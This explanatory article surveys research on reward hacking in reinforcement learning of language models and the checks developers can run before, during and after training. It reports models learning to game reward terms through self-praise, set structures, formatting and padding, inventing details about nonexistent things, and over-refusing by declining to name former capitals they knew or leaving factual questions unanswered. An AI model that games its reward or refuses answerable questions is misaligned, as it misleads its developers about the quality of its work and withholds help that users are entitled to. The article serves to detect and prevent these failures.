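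Their repair penalizes only wrong answers, and only those shorter than the shortest correct answer in the group:

$$\text{penalty}_i = \min\left(\max(L_{\min} - L_i,\ 0),\ P_{\max}\right)$$

Here *L*_i is the length of the wrong answer, *L*_min is the length of the shortest correct one, and *P*_max is a cap. Short correct answers are not penalized, so the model isn't pushed to pad everything. The model can still avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by adding empty text.

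Gulhane and Indurthi tested the repair with three training runs for each version. The repair stopped responses from getting shorter, but accuracy rose on some tests and fell on others. It went from 41.9% to 44.5% on MathVerse and from 25.9% to 24.1% on MATH-Vision. Average accuracy across all five tests was 43.1% both with and without the penalty. The shorter responses may therefore have been less harmful than the researchers feared, at least for answers that a program can check.

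### Rewarding an agent for looking at its files

Agents with tools can skip the work in ways that a chatbot can't. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) studied agents that answer questions about video and audio by typing commands in a sandbox, an isolated workspace. An agent might extract frames from a video with ffmpeg and transcribe the speech with Whisper. When the researchers examined 200 attempts, one recurring failure was answering before looking closely enough at the files.

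They designed the reward for their own agent, Code-X, to penalize ignoring the relevant medium and making malformed tool calls as well as giving a wrong answer. This is a precaution against guessing, not a report of a policy that had learned to game a reward. The larger Code-X model, with 27 billion parameters, reached 43.3% on OmniGAIA, a test that combines several media, and 60.0% on LVOmniBench, which uses long videos. But these results come from supervised training and reinforcement learning together, so they don't show what the penalties contributed.

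A developer who wants to penalize skipping has to detect it. The simplest way is to search the agent's commands for strings such as "ffmpeg" or "whisper", but this also checks surface form. An agent could pass by running ffmpeg on the recording, ignoring the output and guessing.

Tool use can be only loosely tied to success in Chen and colleagues' data. In one attempt, an agent ran speech recognition on an audio guide and got nothing intelligible, then found the place name it needed with Whisper. A search for audio commands would have credited both steps equally. On OmniGAIA, GPT-5.4 at its low reasoning setting used ffmpeg 2.3 percentage points less often in successful attempts than in failed ones. On SocialOmni, a test of social perception, the same model at its highest setting used it 33.3 points more often in successful attempts.

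A strict rule could also penalize agents that find another way to the answer. When the researchers stopped GPT-5.4 from viewing images directly, it scored 64.4% on OmniGAIA, up from 61.4% when it could view them. On LVOmniBench, where more depends on what the video shows, the same restriction lowered its score from 58% to 41%.

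## Checking a combined reward before, during and after training

Many of the developers in these reports discovered a faulty reward only after the training run. They might have caught some of the faults earlier by reading a sample of outputs or logging each term of the reward separately. No single check catches every fault, so developers need several, carried out before, during and after training.

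| Stage | Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Forecast a new term's effect from sampled outputs | A term that works against the task from the start | Harm that begins only after the model has changed |
| During | Log each term separately | A rising total with a flat or falling task term | A task term that is itself biased |
| During | Count groups in which only surface terms vary | Updates that can reinforce only form | Form that rises along with task success |
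| During | Repeat the forecast at checkpoints | An incentive that has grown or reversed | Harm already done |
| After | Compare with a gold reward | Gains that a stronger measure doesn't support | Biases that both rewards share, and losses hidden in an average |
| After | Rerun without each term | Damage that one term causes | Two terms with the same effect, and small differences between runs |
| After | Reformat the outputs and score them again | Gains that come from markup | Padding and invented facts |
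| After | Ask people to compare outputs blind | Faults that automatic judges overlook | Errors that readers can't verify |

### Forecasting the first effect of a new term

Suppose a developer wants to add a bonus for headings to a reward that so far depends only on success. Wang and colleagues describe how to forecast the effect without training. The developer samples several outputs per prompt from the current model and scores each under both the old and new rewards. The forecast is the covariance, within each prompt, between the change in reward and whatever the developer wants to predict, such as success or length.

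Take one prompt with four outputs. The first two succeed and the last three have headings, so success is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the new bonus is (0, 1, 1, 1). The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{0 + 1 + 0 + 0}{4} - \frac{2}{4} \times \frac{3}{4} = -0.125$$

It is negative because headings are more common among the failures, so adding the bonus at first pushes success down.

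The covariance also determines how much an update changes average success. A small update multiplies the probability of output *i* by about 1 + η(*r*_i − *r̄*), where η is the step size and *r̄* is the average reward. Average success then changes by η times the covariance between success and reward. With η = 0.1 and a reward for success alone, the covariance is 0.25 and success rises from 50% to 52.5%. With a 1-point bonus for headings, the rewards become 1, 2, 1 and 1, the covariance falls to 0.125, and success rises to 51.25%, half the gain without the bonus. Success would fall only if the bonus were worth more than 2 points.

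For any quantity *f* that a developer can measure on an output, the forecast is

$$\Delta f \approx \kappa \times \text{mean over prompts of } \text{Cov}(f,\ r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})$$

The factor κ depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. A developer can forecast the direction of a change without knowing κ, but to forecast its size, they have to estimate κ from an earlier change to the same training setup.

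GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, so the developer has to do the same before computing the covariance. In the example, the forecast for success becomes −0.21 with a 1-point bonus and about −0.001 with a 0.1-point bonus, so a small weight makes the bonus nearly harmless on this prompt. If all four outputs fail, the forecast for success is zero, but the forecast for headings is +0.43 at either weight. A developer should therefore forecast the surface feature as well as success.

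Wang and colleagues recommend sampling about 16 outputs for each of a few hundred prompts. The covariance needs to be calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged, because easy questions may get answers that are both correct and tidy. In a pooled sample, this would make headings look helpful even if they made no difference on any one question.

### Testing the forecast in 54 runs

Wang and colleagues tested the method by making controlled changes to a small reward model. They chose four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of outside resources. They expanded the model's training data with pairs of responses that differed in only one feature, then shifted the labels to make the model reward that feature more or less. They made eight altered models this way, plus a control trained on the same pairs without shifting the labels.

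The researchers took six policies already trained for 600 steps and trained each for another 200 steps with each of the nine reward models, making 54 runs. Before the runs began, they calculated every forecast from the covariances and, for comparison, from the changes in how much deleting each feature affects the reward.

Under two of the altered models, which gave more reward for summaries and less for headers, responses kept growing until 48% and 30% of them reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. Wang and colleagues excluded these two from the main analysis under a rule they had set in advance. The other six models and four features gave 24 forecasts, of which 20 had the same sign for all six starting policies. These 20 forecasts and the corresponding deletion prices all gave the correct direction of change by the end of training, so the methods differed only in how well they predicted the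 size of the changes.

| What changed | Share explained by covariance | Share explained by deletion prices |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three, in standard deviations | 82% | 50% |

Most of the difference came from length. Reward models that gave more reward for headers also gave higher scores to the longer responses that contained them. The covariance includes this length effect because it uses the actual scores, while the deletion-based estimates leave it out. Adding back the two runaway models left the covariance result almost unchanged at 83% but lowered the deletion-based result to 15%.

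The 82% somewhat overstates the forecast's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues chose κ for each feature to fit the same runs. For a stricter test, they replaced the original reward model with three better ones and kept the earlier values of κ. The forecast then explained 66% of the change and predicted all seven of the consistent directions correctly. Under GRPO, with κ refitted, it explained 75%.

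These results concern how much formatting and text a model produces. The bigger worry with a combined reward is that the work gets worse, and the evidence that this can be forecast is weaker. Wang and colleagues also ranked the six altered reward models by how much each would widen the gap between training reward and gold reward. The forecast ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual one over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 over steps 160 to 200. A 30-step trial run would have been just as misleading, because the actual ranking had largely reversed by then. The ranking of the three better reward models did not reverse.

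They also applied the method to 13 earlier changes whose results they already knew, including four length penalties. It ranked these changes by their effect on the gap almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.99. For gold reward, the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.51, and the method predicted the right direction for 54% to 69% of the changes. Its forecast that a new term will bring more headings is therefore more trustworthy than its forecast that the term won't harm quality.

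All these tests used a chat policy with 1.7 billion parameters. None involved an agent or a forecast of a pass-or-fail task score, so the worked example goes beyond the evidence. The check is still worth making because it takes little compute. The sampling, scoring and reward-model training for the whole project took less than 100 GPU-hours, while the 54 short runs took about 770.

### Logging the terms separately

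Once training starts, the simplest precaution is to plot each reward term on its own chart. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on an LLM judge's rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for one chosen feature, such as certain words, a set structure or praise for its own answer. In six of eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus. The combined reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell, which separate charts can reveal.

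The problem was judged to have started when two signs appeared together: a widening gap between the combined reward and the rubric score, and a growing share of top-scoring outputs with the rewarded surface feature. The starting point ranged from step 68 to step 478, so the absence of these signs in the first 100 steps is weak evidence that the problem won't appear later. The starting point also depended on the thresholds chosen for the two signs. For the structure bonus on instruction-following tasks, 12 reasonable pairs of thresholds put it between steps 301 and 443.

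The timing is also a reason to be cautious about the forecast. For the first 60 steps, Wang, Hao and colleagues divided the odds of each feature in successful outputs by its odds in failed ones. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common among failures, as headings are in the worked example. The model generally took longest to exploit the features with the lowest ratios. It took until step 478 to exploit self-praise (ratio 0.53), but only until step 116 to exploit the bonus for certain words (ratio 1.09).

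If the same associations held within prompts, a forecast would have suggested that the bonus for certain words was harmless or slightly helpful. But the model trained with the bonus was worse at following instructions than one trained without it. A surface feature that is about equally common in good and bad outputs can look harmless in the forecast and still be easy to exploit.

Logging each term separately doesn't help when the task term itself is biased, or when a reward model gives only a single score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a check for these cases called Evaluator Stress Tests. During training, developers edit copies of the model's outputs, changing the format of some and damaging the content of others, and compare how much each kind of edit changes the score. If scores are rising and respond more to format than to content, the model is probably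 exploiting the format.

### Finding updates that reward only form

Average scores can hide GRPO groups in which every rollout has the same task score, so only the other reward terms affect the update. A developer can count these groups at each training step.

For a task that the model passes with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* independent attempts all pass or all fail is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

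With a 5% success rate and groups of eight, every output fails in about 66% of groups. If 70% of outputs are well formatted, independently of success, then format varies in 94% of those groups. In about 62% of all groups, rewards therefore differ only because of format, and only 34% of groups contain any information about success. The developer could choose easier prompts or apply the format term only to successful outputs.

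Exact ties are rare if the task score has many levels. A more general measure is the share of a group's reward variance that comes from term *k*:

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\text{Cov}(w_k r_k,\ r)}{\text{Var}(r)}$$

The shares of all the terms add up to 1. In the worked example with a 1-point bonus, success accounts for two thirds of the variance and headings for one third. In a group where only headings vary, their share is 1. These shares are only arithmetic, and no experiment described here has tested whether they work as a warning sign. They also can't reveal a problem when good form and success rise together, because form's share may then reflect its correlation with good work.

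### Repeating the forecast at checkpoints

The covariance depends on what the model currently writes, so it can change during training. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues reduced how much a reward model rewarded formatting, then trained three policies against it for 400 steps. They then sampled new responses and recalculated the covariance.

The result depended on the KL penalty, a deduction that keeps a model close to its starting point. The incentive to remove formatting roughly doubled under a strong penalty but reversed in all three policies when the penalty was a quarter as strong, meaning the altered reward model encouraged formatting relative to the control. Wang and colleagues don't know why. When the reward model instead valued formatting more, the incentive to remove it under the strong penalty shrank to about two thirds of its original size.

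A developer could repeat the forecast at fixed intervals, or whenever the model has moved far from where it started. The usual measure of that distance is KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. In the 54-run test, the reward models that moved the policy furthest also tended to produce the largest late increases in unearned reward (training reward minus gold reward). But in a later experiment designed to check this, gold reward did not fall with distance. A more basic limitation, according to the survey, is that KL divergence treats all changes alike, so it can't distinguish a model that has learned to solve problems from one that has learned to flatter the reader. It is therefore more useful for deciding when to repeat the forecast than for detecting that training has gone wrong.

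A covariance near zero late in training can also be misleading, because it may mean only that every output now has the required tags. The 0.5B model described earlier had already lost most of its accuracy by that point.

### Comparing the reward with a gold reward

A gold reward is a stronger measure of quality that developers keep out of training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the group behind the forecast put both rewards on the same scale, in standard deviations, and calculated how much of the training reward's gain the gold reward did not support:

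$$\text{unsupported share} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in training reward}}$$

The unsupported share is the part of the rise in training reward that gold reward doesn't match. If training reward rises by 1.0 and gold reward by 0.6, the unsupported share is 40%. Across four pairings of policy and reward model, it was between 41% and 66% at the end of training. In one run it grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Gold reward in that run peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, and comparing only the first and last models would not have shown when further training stopped helping.

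*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar pattern in medicine and science. With GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge, the training reward rose until the end of training or close to it, while scores from a panel of three leading models peaked earlier. In medicine, the share of rubric criteria newly marked as satisfied by GPT-4o-mini but rejected by all three panel models rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger training judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

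Calling three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the paper also proposes a cheaper signal. The developer samples answers from the policy with the rubric in the prompt, then measures how much less probability the policy assigns to those answers when the rubric is removed. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the three models' highest scores. Neither the gap nor those scores can show what the rubric leaves out.

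Gold scores can also be used in the reward. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* replaced the training score with the gold score on randomly chosen rollouts and penalized those with too much unearned reward. Separate judges preferred the final model to its starting version 66.6% of the time without these audits and 71.4% of the time when 20% of rollouts were audited. A length penalty, the more familiar remedy, lowered the figure to 60.4%. Gold scores that affect training no longer provide an independent test, so the final comparison used other judges.

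### Biases that a gold reward can share

A gold reward is only useful if its mistakes differ from those of the training reward. In the medical case described earlier, from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judges using the training rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without a rubric preferred the untrained one. On a seven-point scale, the judges without a rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, so a longer answer had more chances to score.

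Changing the rubric as well as the judge helps with this, as does ranking models by their worst score on several rubrics. But different judges can also share biases that come from neither the rubric nor the prompt. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0. An LLM judge decided which answers were correct.

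The judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included 12 about such capitals that Llama-3.1-8B could name, and one strict judge rejected 11 of its answers. On questions not used in training, the trained model refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states that it could name before. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

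Adding more judges did not help. Of the correct answers that one judge rejected, 76% to 88% were also rejected by at least two of three judges from other laboratories. Training on a majority vote of five equally strict judges made the two models refuse questions on 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. A gold reward built from the same kinds of judges would probably have given these refusals a high score.

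The average gold score can hide such a loss even when the gold reward has no errors. With two of the judges at a more lenient setting, Llama's true score was 81 to 82 out of 100, almost the same as the 82 it got with the most lenient setting. Yet it refused 42% of the prompts about former capitals with one judge and 38% with the other. Developers therefore need to break gold scores down by kind of prompt, using an answer key or human labels where possible. A stronger judge may also help, but Yue and Vance's results don't show whether it does. Training with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge caused no loss on the capitals, but neither did training with a small judge at its equally lenient default setting.

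Testing on new prompts does not remove surface effects. In all eight runs, a reward for long answers also made answers longer on questions outside the training set. A high score from the training reward on new prompts may therefore show only that the model has learned a style that raises the reward on any prompt. But Yue and Vance found that the style can sometimes help. After one judge led Llama to answer in full sentences, Llama correctly answered a third of the questions it had previously got wrong on one dataset.

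### Reruns, reformatted outputs and human readers

A developer can test whether a term caused a problem by repeating the training without that term and changing nothing else. This complements the form-only control, which removes the task term instead. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a comparison model this way for their instruction-following runs. The table gives scores on an instruction-following benchmark and on Arena-Hard, a general test in which an LLM compares pairs of answers.

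| Training reward | Instruction following | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Rubric score only | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| With a bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| With a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| With a bonus for a set structure | 27.3 | 7.0 |

Each of the three bonuses lowered instruction following by at least 6 points compared with the rubric score alone. The most damaging one taught the model to praise itself, yet that model did better on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, than the one trained without a bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the judge happened to favor the model's new habits. A developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have kept this bonus.

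As with deleting features, removing terms one at a time can hide an effect that two of them share, so the developer should also try removing both together. The developer needs repeated runs before attributing a small difference to a removed term.

Reformatting outputs takes far fewer resources than retraining a model. The developer rewrites the old and new models' outputs in the same plain style and scores them again, or uses a grading program that accepts answers in any format. If the new model no longer scores higher, its lead came from presentation.

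A developer also needs questions designed to test for specific faults, because reformatting can't expose a model that has learned to exploit content. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, policies trained with one reward model invented details about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning. Policies trained with another reward model did this much less often, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

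Blind human comparison is the most direct check on whether people find the work better. The readers shouldn't know which model wrote which output or what the training was meant to change, and the outputs should appear in random order. A developer needs about 190 independent comparisons, not counting ties, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference at the 5% significance level, and about 50 to have the same chance of detecting a 70–30 preference.

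Formatting can sway people too, and few readers will check every fact in a long report. To measure the effect of formatting, a developer can show readers some pairs of outputs as written and others with both outputs in the same plain style. If readers prefer the new model only when they see the original formatting, the training has improved its presentation and probably little else. Someone still has to check the claims against their sources to assess factual accuracy.
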